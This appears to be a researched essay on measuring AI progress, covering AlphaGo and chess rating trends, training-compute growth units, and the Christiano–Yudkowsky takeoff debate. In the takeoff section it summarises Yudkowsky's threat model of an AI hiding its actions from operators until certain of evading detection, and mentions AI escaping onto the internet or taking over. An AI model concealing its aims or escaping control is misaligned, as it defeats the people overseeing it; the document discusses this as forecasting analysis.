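| One machine, 2015 | 2,890 | 961 | 250 to 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Fan, October 2015 | 3,144 | 1,215 | 1,100 to 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Lee, March 2016 | 3,739 | 1,810 | 33,000 to 1 | 7 | 12 |
| Master, January 2017 | 4,858 | 2,929 | 21 million to 1 | 11 | 18 |
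| Zero, October 2017 | 5,185 | 3,256 | 140 million to 1 | 12 | 20 |

The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was not a discontinuity by AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, whichever of the two earlier paces is used for comparison. Master was more than ten years ahead at both paces, but it built on two earlier jumps. From October 2015 to October 2017, the best rating rose by about 1,000 points a year, four to seven times the old pace. Go therefore made five to eight years of progress in one step, then progressed much faster than before for two years.

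The win rate shows little of this. AlphaGo on one machine won 494 of its 495 games against other programs, so no later version could do visibly better against them. Master's 60–0 record is only slightly more informative. A player leading by about 500 points would have a one-in-twenty chance of such a streak, so Master's lead was probably at least that large, but it could have been 600 points or 1,600.

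The large odds in the table are also extrapolations, since Zero and Crazy Stone have not played 140 million games against each other. Their ratings are connected through chains of games against intermediate opponents, and some of the results don't match what the ratings predict. With four handicap stones, Crazy Stone's rating was 2,526, which implies that AlphaGo would win 89% of their games. AlphaGo won 77%, which corresponds to a lead of 210 points instead of 364. That 154-point difference equals up to a year of earlier progress.

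Earlier progress in Go was also uneven. Grace describes a challenge, held until 2000, in which the best program played strong teenagers for prizes. The handicap programs needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not fall at all during a separate three-year period. Part of this unevenness is an artifact, because the recorded handicap could only move two stones at a time. Still, there had been a four-stone jump before AlphaGo, which was four to six stones ahead of Crazy Stone when running on a single machine.

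Many people had thought a victory over a professional was at least a decade away. But Crazy Stone was only 979 rating points behind Fan Hui, a gap that programs would have closed in four to seven years at their old pace. So some of the surprise came from forecasts that were more pessimistic than the trend.

### The same program on less hardware

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, took AlphaGo as evidence that AI progress can jump. He argues, in a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI and yet "broke trends on Go performance". One reply is that DeepMind spent far more than its predecessors. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most earlier Go programs. The first AlphaGo paper has twenty authors, who trained the networks on 50 GPUs for about a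 month.

In a list of promising projects quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, AI Impacts described Go, "adjusted for hardware", as a particularly important case to test. Go was not among the 38 trends that the group eventually completed.

The hardware varied. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs against Fan Hui. But the large machine contributed only 250 of AlphaGo's points. AlphaGo earned the other 961 on a single machine of the type its rivals used, although the rivals could not use the machine's eight GPUs.

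AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone shrinks to 809 rating points when it has only two GPUs and 252 when it has one, in both cases with two seconds a move instead of the five its rivals had. The drop from two GPUs to one is so steep that there is no single figure for its lead on "the same hardware."

Holding hardware fixed also changes the trend. Grace estimated that better hardware accounted for about half of the earlier progress in Go, so software alone had been adding perhaps 75 to 115 rating points a year. Against that trend, AlphaGo was two to three years ahead on one GPU, seven to eleven on two, and eight to thirteen on eight. The unadjusted figure is four to six years, so adjusting for hardware can make AlphaGo look either less or more exceptional.

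The hardware used during play explains little of the later gains. AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 of Google's specialized AI chips, while Master ran on four and was rated 1,119 points higher. Zero's neural network was rated 3,055 without looking ahead, more than 1,100 points above Crazy Stone. These comparisons leave out training, which for Zero took 40 days and 29 million games.

### Fifty points a year in chess

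Chess programs had no comparable burst. Grace found that they gained about 50 points a year for four decades, and hardware again accounted for roughly half of the gain. A gain of 50 points raises a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent by a third. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the best program on a Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years of progress. It was partly an artifact, because the testers moved to faster computers at about the time when a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the average program on the list gained 120 points.

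The 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, is the best-known event in computer chess, and it fits this gradual picture. Winning one match does not prove a higher rating, and the best program on the Swedish list did not pass the human record until 2006.

Even in chess, whether progress looks steady depends on the unit. Each time a program's speed doubles, its rating rises by a roughly constant amount. If computers double in speed at regular intervals, the number of positions a program examines grows exponentially while its rating rises roughly linearly.

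### How long AI took to cross the human range

AI Impacts used these histories to estimate how long AI takes to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) puts the start at 1957, when a program played at about 800 points, and the end at 2006, when one reached 2,902. That is 49 years, at an average of 43 points a year, though the early ratings come from a chart without a clear source. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates more than thirty years, from some time before 1987 to 2017.

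AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds two rougher cases. In checkers, AI took about forty years to go from challenging a respectable amateur in 1952 to beating the second-highest-rated player in history in 1994. In the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI took only two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best. The researchers guessed that AI would have needed at least a decade to cross the whole human range in *Jeopardy!*

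In Go, too, the unit affects how progress appears to be spread over time. On computer-go.info's conversion, the top professional grade, 9 dan, is about 38 stones above a beginner's 30 kyu. Professional grades are only a third of a stone apart, so all nine fit into the last 2⅔ stones, or 7% of the range. Programs took about three decades to reach the level of strong amateurs. AlphaGo then went from beating Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional, to beating the world's top-ranked player in 19 months. Measured in stones, that last stretch was short, and at the old pace of one stone a year it would have taken less than three years. Someone who follows only professional Go would have seen AI go from not competing at that level to beating the best player in about a year and a half.

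### Chess ability in standard deviations

Population z-scores are another way to express the human range. AI Impacts gives approximate ratings of 800 for a chess beginner, 1,500 for an average player and 2,200 for a professional, and Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882. AI Impacts gives no standard deviation, so the table assumes 300 points and a bell curve, purely for illustration. The last column applies the same method to strength measured as each player's odds against an average player.

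| Player | Elo | Odds against the average player | z-score in Elo points | z-score in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 800 | 1 to 56 | −2.3 | −0.23 |
| Average player | 1,500 | 1 to 1 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Professional | 2,200 | 56 to 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Carlsen, 2014 | 2,882 | 2,900 to 1 | 4.6 | 148 |
| Best program, July 2020 | 3,558 | 140,000 to 1 | 6.9 | 7,300 |

(The average player is slightly below zero in the last column because a few very strong players pull up the mean.)

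Both columns of z-scores rank the same people in the same order. In Elo points, the program's lead over Carlsen is half as large as Carlsen's lead over the average player, but in odds it is 48 times as large. A standard deviation measures the spread of human players on one particular scale, so using it for a program extends that scale beyond the human range. Distances there are compressed on logarithmic scales, such as Elo, and stretched on multiplicative ones, such as odds.

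The choice of population matters just as much. If ratings among professionals had a standard deviation of 100 points, the program's lead over Carlsen would be 6.8 standard deviations instead of 2.3.

Some z-scores come from ranks instead of points. If chess ability follows a bell curve, the best of ten million players is 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. This method works without any rating system, but it cannot give a z-score to a program that beats all ten million, because every such program has the same rank. Only about one person in 300 billion would have a z-score of 6.9 or higher, and fewer people than that have ever lived.

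### The village idiot and Einstein

Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) summarizes Yudkowsky's best-known argument about the human range, which concerns intelligence in general. Yudkowsky argues that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is trivial compared with the immense gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, whether measured by number of neurons, differences in brain structure or the evolutionary work involved, though people tend to treat the two gaps as about equal. If AI moves up such a scale at a roughly steady pace, it will pass from the "village idiot" to Einstein almost at once.

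AI Impacts replies that human performance varies enormously. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students, a third of entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Runners' bodies have nearly the same design, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

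In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, AI Impacts argues that similar brains can perform very differently because harmful mutations keep appearing. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but an engineer learns little from this about how hard the machine was to design or would be to improve. The group therefore rejects outright the inference that AI will cross the range of human ability quickly because human brains are similar. It acknowledges that the same reasoning limits its own case. People would differ widely whether or not intelligence were easy to improve, so their differences are weak evidence about how fast AI will progress.

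Yudkowsky's scale measures what goes into a mind, while the reply measures what the mind produces. Chess ratings, on which the human range is thousands of points wide, cannot show the gap between mice and chimpanzees, since neither can play. Neuron counts show that gap clearly but barely separate one person from another. A logarithmic scale can also make a tenfold difference in output look small. A reader's comment on the blog Overcoming Bias mentions the "sentience quotient", a logarithmic scale on which all humans are at about 13 and a superintelligence could reach 50. If research output were on a similar scale, with one unit for each factor of ten, the best researcher in a laboratory, who produces ten times as much as the least productive, would be only one unit higher. Another reader objected that the quotient measures information processing, not intelligence.

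The most relevant scale for predicting how long AI will take is the effort needed to build a machine at each level. By that measure, the record in games supports AI Impacts' view. The first complete chess program already played like a beginner, so nearly all the work up to 2006 went into crossing the human range. Slate Star Codex found the group's evidence very convincing. But most of that evidence comes from board games, which people invented to challenge each other, and a general ability might behave differently.

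Yudkowsky has since conceded on social media that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He also described the distance as less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey. That is about five years, which is short compared with the history of AI but very long for anyone who had expected it to take weeks.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects the idea of a single line from mouse to Einstein. It argues that AI will combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others, so any reduction to one number is arbitrary. On this view, AI passes the village idiot on different dates for different tasks.

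### Research taste beyond the best researcher

Some forecasts need a scale that continues past the best human. The AI Futures Project, which models how AI could speed up AI research, uses one for "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. It expresses an AI's taste in standard deviations of taste among human researchers. In its models, this number rises as AI improves, and each additional standard deviation multiplies the value of research per experiment by a fixed factor.

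An invented example shows how much can depend on the way standard deviations are converted into research value. Suppose the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median and gets four times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. If each standard deviation multiplies the value by the same factor, that factor is 1.59, and an AI at nine standard deviations gets 64 times as much as the median researcher. If each one adds the same amount instead, the AI gets only 10 times as much. Both rules give the same values for the median and best researchers. For a researcher halfway between those two, they give 2 and 2.5 times the median, a difference that would be very hard to detect in data on real researchers.

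The forecaster must also assume that taste has no ceiling just above the best human, and that AI keeps gaining standard deviations at a predictable pace after that. Chess gives some support for a steady pace, since the best program gained 43 points a year on its way to the human record and 47 a year over the next 14 years. But chess programs can play one another, which lets testers extend the scale well beyond Carlsen. Extending a scale of research taste in the same way would require comparing AI systems by the results of the experiments they choose.

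## Training compute: doubling times, orders of magnitude and added capacity

The AlphaGo programs also took an unusual amount of computing to train. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns. It is on a ratio scale, and researchers have tracked it across the whole field of AI. They can use it to compare a Go program with a translation system, but they have disagreed about whether the AlphaGo programs fit the trend in training compute or broke it.

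### A doubling every 3.4 months

According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, took 300,000 times as much as AlexNet had in 2012. If compute had doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law for the number of transistors on a chip, it would have grown only sevenfold. (OpenAI's original wording, which AI Impacts quoted, assumed an 18-month doubling and gave twelvefold.)

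OpenAI based its trend on only 15 systems, chosen because they were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. A different selection gives a very different line. OpenAI listed the Transformer separately, among important results that had needed little compute. The Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, appeared in June 2017. OpenAI estimated that its training took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second. AlexNet had taken about 0.0058 almost five years earlier, so a line from AlexNet to the Transformer rises only 15-fold, doubling every 14 or 15 months. Four months later, AlphaGo Zero used about 20,000 times as much compute as the Transformer.

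OpenAI treated AlphaGo Zero as the point a very steep trend had reached by 2017, rather than as a jump. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. But *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) points out that it did not continue. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, GPT-3 would have used about 550 times as much.

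### A separate group of very large models

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Although growth accelerated, the researchers noticed no jump in the level of compute around 2010, and starting the faster trend in 2012 instead barely changes its slope.

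They put the largest systems, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, in a separate group whose training compute was two to three orders of magnitude above the rest and doubled only about every ten months. Compute for the other models kept growing at nearly the same rate, doubling every 5.3 months up to 2016 and every 5.9 months afterward. In this picture, a few companies with large budgets jumped above the trend, and their training compute then grew more slowly than everyone else's.

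Sevilla and colleagues chose the members of the large group by intuition and later justified the choice with a threshold. A model belongs if its compute is more than 0.76 standard deviations above that of models from around the same time. This threshold picked out 20 of 83 models, or 24%, but 22% of the points in any bell curve lie above 0.76 standard deviations, so it would have produced a "large-scale" group even if there were only one population of models. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 adds twelve models but changes the group's doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the doubling time is less sensitive to the threshold than the membership is. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that they were not confident in the distinction.

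There are better reasons than the threshold for splitting the models into two groups. The split fits the data after 2017, when OpenAI's single trend line failed. Costs also suggest a break, since outside estimates put AlphaGo Zero at $35 million and GPT-3, three years later, at about $4.6 million. But among models that set a new record for compute, the trend is equally fast before and after September 2015.

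Splitting a trend at a chosen date can create a jump that did not happen. Using all the models from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero from December 2017, Sevilla and colleagues got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's. From AlphaZero to early 2022 they got 4.5 months. One line through the whole period gives 5.7 months, slower than either part. This is possible because the two shorter lines do not meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ operations and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentyfold drop that did not occur in December 2017. All seven of the very large systems in the first period come from its last 27 months, so they raise the end of the first line.

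The size of the AlphaGo-era jump depends on the unit and on whether the trend accounts for the change in growth rate in 2010. According to the fitted lines, models in the large group used about 1,300 times as much compute as ordinary models at the start of 2016. At the 2010 to 2016 growth rate, that is 4.6 years of progress, well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. Measured against the pre-2010 trend, in which compute doubled every 21 months, the same systems were about 37 years ahead. But the ordinary models of 2016 were also almost 19 years ahead of that trend, which should have cast doubt on it.

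By early 2022 the large models used only 30 times as much training compute as ordinary ones, so some of the step looks like progress that came early. But the absolute gap, measured in operations, had grown about 145-fold.

### The same growth in three units

Epoch AI, a research group Sevilla co-founded, publishes the current estimate. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The trend covers the top five models. This rule relies less on visual judgment than the 2022 grouping did, although using the top three or top twenty might give a different slope.

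The dashboard lets readers switch between a yearly multiplier, a doubling time and orders of magnitude per year. The table converts the main estimates into all three.

| Trend | Doubling time | Multiplier a year | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 | 0.63 |
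| Sevilla and colleagues, large models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI, largest runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 | 1.06 |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models, since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 | 0.70 |

Doubling times and orders of magnitude per year carry the same information but give different impressions of an acceleration. Cutting the doubling time from 21.3 months to 5.7 shortens it by 15.6 months, while cutting it from 5.7 to 3.4 shortens it by only 2.3. In orders of magnitude per year, the two changes are almost equal, raising the growth rate by 0.46 and 0.43.

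Sevilla has argued for orders of magnitude a year, mainly because they add up. Suppose that spending on training runs doubles every 0.6 years and the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. To combine the doubling times, one has to add their reciprocals and invert the result:

1 / (1/0.6 + 1/2.5) = 0.48 years

Few people can combine doubling times in their heads. Orders of magnitude can simply be added: spending grows by 0.50 a year and compute per dollar by 0.12, so training compute grows by 0.62. Adding percentages gives the wrong answer when growth is this fast. Spending rises by 217% a year and compute per dollar by 32%, which add up to 249% but compound to 319%. People also tend to read "a 200% increase" as a doubling, when it is a tripling.

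Orders of magnitude also make distances easy to work out. A training run of 10²⁵ operations is five orders of magnitude short of the equivalent of 10³⁰. If three sources of growth add 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, closing that gap takes five years. If the first source stops, it takes a little over eight.

The same check works for Epoch AI's current figures. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year (0.54 OOM) and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold (0.17), which add up to 0.71, close to the measured 0.70. Growth in training compute can also be split into faster supercomputers and longer training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or 0.40 OOM a year. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have also been getting 1.4 times longer each year, which adds 0.15. It expects them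 to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, by around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing made up for it, growth in training compute would fall from 0.70 to 0.55 OOM a year, or from 5-fold to 3.6-fold.

Doubling times also distort uncertainty, because they approach infinity as growth approaches zero. In one fit, Sevilla and colleagues estimated the large models' growth at 0.3 OOM a year, with an interval of 0.1 to 0.5. As a doubling time, the estimate is 10.7 months, with an interval of 7.9 to 25.6, which makes slow growth look far more uncertain than fast growth.

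The case against Sevilla's unit is that few people outside the field understand it. Few readers would correctly interpret "0.1 OOMs", while doublings per year would add up just as well and use a word policymakers know. Epoch AI chose the yearly multiplier as its default, but multipliers can mislead. People who hear that GPT-4 took 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 may imagine a model 100 times as good, and "two orders of magnitude" probably gives a better idea of the improvement.

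### Slower growth and larger additions

The choice of unit matters more when the growth rate changes. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, during the surge that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. The table applies these two rates to quarterly sales starting at 1.

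| Start of year | Sales per quarter | Increase over the year before | Ratio | Log-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0.78 OOM |
| 2025 | 15 | 9 | 2.5 | 0.40 OOM |
| 2026 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 0.40 OOM |

The log-rate roughly halved, but companies bought more new capacity every year, and the yearly increase kept getting larger. The increase would have shrunk in 2024 only if sales had grown less than 1.83-fold. It is therefore correct to say of this series both that the chip boom is slowing down and that it is bigger than ever.

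Sales also differ from the total stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. So of every 100 units of capacity at the end of 2025, about 67 were added that year, 25 the year before and 9 earlier still. By the same arithmetic, the stock had grown almost fourfold in 2024, so its growth was slowing too, but later and more gently than growth in sales. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson, January 2026) gives a single growth rate for total capacity, 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which doesn't show that anything changed in 2024.

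It is unclear whether growth has slowed further since then. Epoch AI sees some evidence that it has, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The estimates are also rough, with intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* that mostly span a factor of two. The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, so a total that ignored these different start dates would show some growth that came only from adding designers to the data.

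Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match its peak rate of 8-bit operations. Counting chips instead can show much slower growth. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You reports that the number of Google TPU chips shipped rose by about 65% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while their total computing power doubled. Growth can also be faster when measured by useful work. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

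### Compute on a logarithmic axis

The absolute additions of hardware in the chip boom matter to a power company because electricity demand depends on the amount of hardware. The log-rate may matter more for the ability of the best models, because ability often rises by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in compute.

Researchers usually plot this relation with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where it forms a straight line. The line represents steeply diminishing returns per unit of compute, even though it looks like steady progress. Suppose a model's score rises by 5 points for each factor of ten. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 takes 9 more units, which add about half a point each on average. The next 5 points take 90 more units, and the 5 after that take 900, which add less than a hundredth of a point each on average.

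As with chess ratings, diminishing returns need not slow progress over time if compute grows exponentially. When compute grows by 0.70 OOM a year, the score in this example rises by 3.5 points a year. If growth fell to 0.35 OOM a year, the score would rise by only 1.75 points a year, even though developers would still add more compute each year than the year before. If they added the same amount of compute each year, the annual gain in score would keep shrinking but never reach zero.

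A logarithmic compute axis can also make a gradual relation look sudden. If a score were proportional to compute, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute might give 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 points. On an ordinary axis, these scores form a straight line through zero. On a logarithmic axis, they stay near zero for two orders of magnitude and then rise steeply. A sharp benchmark gain on such a chart may therefore reflect a gradual relation, though the way the answers are scored can also matter.

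### From compute to ability

OpenAI chose to track compute partly because it is much easier to count than new ideas or the quality of data. But compute and ability do not always jump at the same time. The record for training compute hardly moved between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, even though the first played Go and the second could write essays. Epoch AI fits a single trend line to training compute from 2020, but its index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

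Better algorithms are one reason capability can grow at a different rate from training compute. OpenAI later estimated that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level a year later with an eighth of the compute. In translation, the Transformer beat a three-year-old design with 61 times less compute, a gain of 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. That is about as fast as training compute has grown, but a chart of training compute omits such gains or even shows them as a decline.

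Compute can still help explain a jump that someone has found by other means. If scores rise by 5 points for every tenfold increase in compute, a developer who trains with 1,000 times as much compute as the trend predicts should get about 15 extra points at once. An unusually large training run is therefore a possible cause of the jump that some people see in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But this forecast holds only if scores keep rising at the same rate and other developers have not found a way to reach the same score with less compute.

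Forecasters try to account for better algorithms by using "effective compute", which treats halving the operations an algorithm needs as equivalent to doubling compute. To estimate it, they have to measure how much compute old and new methods need to reach the same level of performance. The adjusted trend therefore already relies on a measure of ability, and if the new method's advantage is larger on one benchmark than on another, the two benchmarks will give different estimates of how fast effective compute has grown.

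## The Christiano–Yudkowsky dispute over takeoff speed

Trends in compute and ability are not enough to tell how suddenly AI will change the world. In the best-known dispute on this question, Yudkowsky expects an abrupt change and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a more gradual one. Christiano defined his view in terms of economic growth in a February 2018 essay. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), one of several written debates from that year that other writers joined.

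### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as world output (the total value of goods and services produced in a year) doubling over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. In a fast takeoff, as he describes it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between.

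| Doubling time | Growth a year | Log-rate |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | 0.013 OOM a year |
| 8 years | 9% | 0.038 OOM a year |
| 4 years | 19% | 0.075 OOM a year |
| 2 years | 41% | 0.15 OOM a year |
| 1 year | 100% | 0.30 OOM a year |
| 2.4 months | 3,000% | 1.49 OOM a year |

A slow takeoff would still be extremely fast by present standards. In each year of a four-year doubling, the world economy would grow by about 19%, as much as it does in almost six years at 3%. The rise from 3% to 19% is much smaller than the rise from 19% to 100% in percentage points, but it is larger in log-rates, which increase 5.9-fold in the first rise and fourfold in the second.

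Christiano concluded that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects to come later. Christiano is measuring time relative to the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), while Yudkowsky is using calendar dates. Suppose that in one future nothing much happens until superintelligence arrives in 2035, and in another, growth reaches 19% in 2036 and superintelligence arrives in 2042. The second world changes six years before superintelligence arrives, while the first changes only when it arrives. But the second world's change still comes a year later by the calendar.

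### A smooth curve whose growth rate keeps rising

Christiano has described AI as another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth that the world economy is already undergoing, with a rising rate but no break. The simplest hyperbola is

output = C / (T − t)

where t is the date, T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity, and C is a constant. Output doubles each time the remaining time halves. If T is 32 years away, the first doubling takes 16 years, and the next four take 8, 4, 2 and 1. The average log-rate doubles each time, from 0.019 to 0.30 OOM a year. On a logarithmic axis the curve bends upward ever more steeply, but the reciprocal of output falls in a straight line, by 1/32 of its starting value each year. There is no step in the level and no sudden change in the slope.

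Whether this curve contains a discontinuity depends on the trend an analyst compares it with. At the rate of an exponential fitted to the first doubling, the last doubling would take 16 years. It takes one, so it is 15 years ahead of that trend and exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. An analyst who uses the hyperbola as the trend would find no discontinuity, because the last doubling occurs exactly when the hyperbola predicts.

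This hyperbola also meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, since the four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins, but a steep enough hyperbola would not. If output follows C / (T − t)^k, each doubling takes 2^(−1/k) times as long as the one before. The four-year doubling ends by the time the one-year doubling begins only if that factor is at least a quarter, which requires k to be at least ½. With k = ¼, each doubling takes a sixteenth as long as the last, and the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition although the curve is smooth. If growth instead jumped overnight from 3% to 19%, stayed there for four years and then jumped to 100%, the takeoff would be slow despite two breaks in the growth rate. The definition therefore measures how quickly growth accelerates, not whether the growth rate jumps.

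For this reason, some later writers on takeoff replaced the contrast between "slow" and "fast" with one between "discontinuous" and "fast but continuous". They called progress discontinuous if either the level of AI capability or its rate of improvement jumps. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of takeoff, the rate jumps once when AI reaches the human level and again when AI begins to do most of the work of improving itself. In the continuous version, AI speeds up research a little before it speeds it up a lot. If the research is equally hard in both cases, progress picks up earlier and superintelligence arrives sooner than in Bostrom's picture, but the final pace is about the same. Christiano has said that most people working on AI safety agree that progress would be very fast once AI reached the human level, and mainly disagree about what happens before then.

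### Why smooth inputs might not give smooth effects

Yudkowsky accepts that smooth curves exist but denies that they show when a dangerous ability will arrive. He expects that someone will be able to look back and find earlier AI systems that foreshadowed the decisive one. In his main scenario, world output stays on trend, growing by about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone, with no year of 3,000% growth.

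One of Yudkowsky's examples is a nuclear chain reaction. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Starting from a million neutrons, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 45 after 10,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001 leaves about 22 billion. The log-rate barely changes, from −0.0004 to +0.0004 OOM per generation, but the reaction grows without limit instead of dying out. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could behave similarly. Christiano's essay had argued that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement. Yudkowsky replied that the gap between them might be a month or an hour.

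He also expects incentives to change abruptly. An AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because they might catch it. Once it was certain it could hide everything, it could act, so its behavior would change suddenly even though its skill at hiding had grown smoothly. He sees laws and institutions as another threshold, because designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes up most of the time.

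Christiano argues for smooth effects on the grounds that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it usually comes earlier. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would also have almost as large an impact. He reasons that if someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly profitable to raise half that sum to train one that could merely transform the world. He thinks this argument has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

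Yudkowsky cited human evolution in reply. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but not 10% of humanity's impact. He added that no one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Christiano thinks evolution is a poor guide because it was not selecting for usefulness. He argues that a process changes gradually on the measure it optimizes but can change very quickly on others, and that AI developers will optimize for usefulness directly.

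AI Impacts' historical cases give that reply some support, but it applies less well to concealment, because no company is trying to sell that. By Christiano's reasoning, an ability can improve suddenly if it is a by-product of training rather than the goal.

The independent writer Gwern objected that an investor who extrapolated the steady improvement of horses a century ago would have missed the car. Christiano accepted that new methods often overtake old ones, but he said they usually start out worse, so the best available performance rises without a jump. He guessed that, on a logarithmic scale, about 10% of algorithmic progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps and 90% from fairly smooth improvement. A critic replied that a few jumps can still matter more than everything else if some new technologies have far larger effects than others.

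### Was GPT-3 a jump?

The writers tested these views on OpenAI's GPT-3. Researchers often score language models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity expresses the same measure in bits. If perplexity falls from 40 to 20 and then to 10, the second improvement is half as large as the first in perplexity, but each is an improvement of one bit.

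One participant plotted the record scores on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and found that GPT-3 was about one or two years of ordinary progress ahead of the trend. He considered this a discontinuity, "but not a very shocking one".

Gwern replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its score on the Penn Treebank. He argued that a score of 0.80 bits per character does not explain why a model is useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. Going from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next character from 54% to 57%, but it makes a correct passage of a thousand characters 10³⁰ times as probable. Depending on the unit, the improvement looks small or enormous, and neither unit measures whether the model can write a working program.

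Gwern then said he would want a forecast to cover the score at which a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, the date at which AI would solve particular benchmarks, and the next ability to appear. Extending the trend in perplexity predicts none of these. In Go, by contrast, the rating measures the goal itself. Another participant said a useful forecast for Go could be made by plotting the trend in Elo ratings, adding a horizontal line at the level of human professionals, and reading off when programs would start to win. For perplexity, nobody knew where to draw that line. Yudkowsky said that someone who had watched several other planets develop AI could have predicted the sudden events from the smooth trends, but nobody has had that opportunity.

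Christiano replied that forecasters usually extrapolate performance on tasks they care about, not perplexity. He offered to make predictions about the jobs AI does, the money people pay for it, or any benchmark then in use, and asked Yudkowsky to propose something else if those were the wrong measures. The participant who had plotted the Penn Treebank scores mentioned a Google paper on chatbots in which perplexity was almost linearly related to human ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were. That participant also found it suspicious that the continuous quantities were easy to measure and the discontinuous ones were not.

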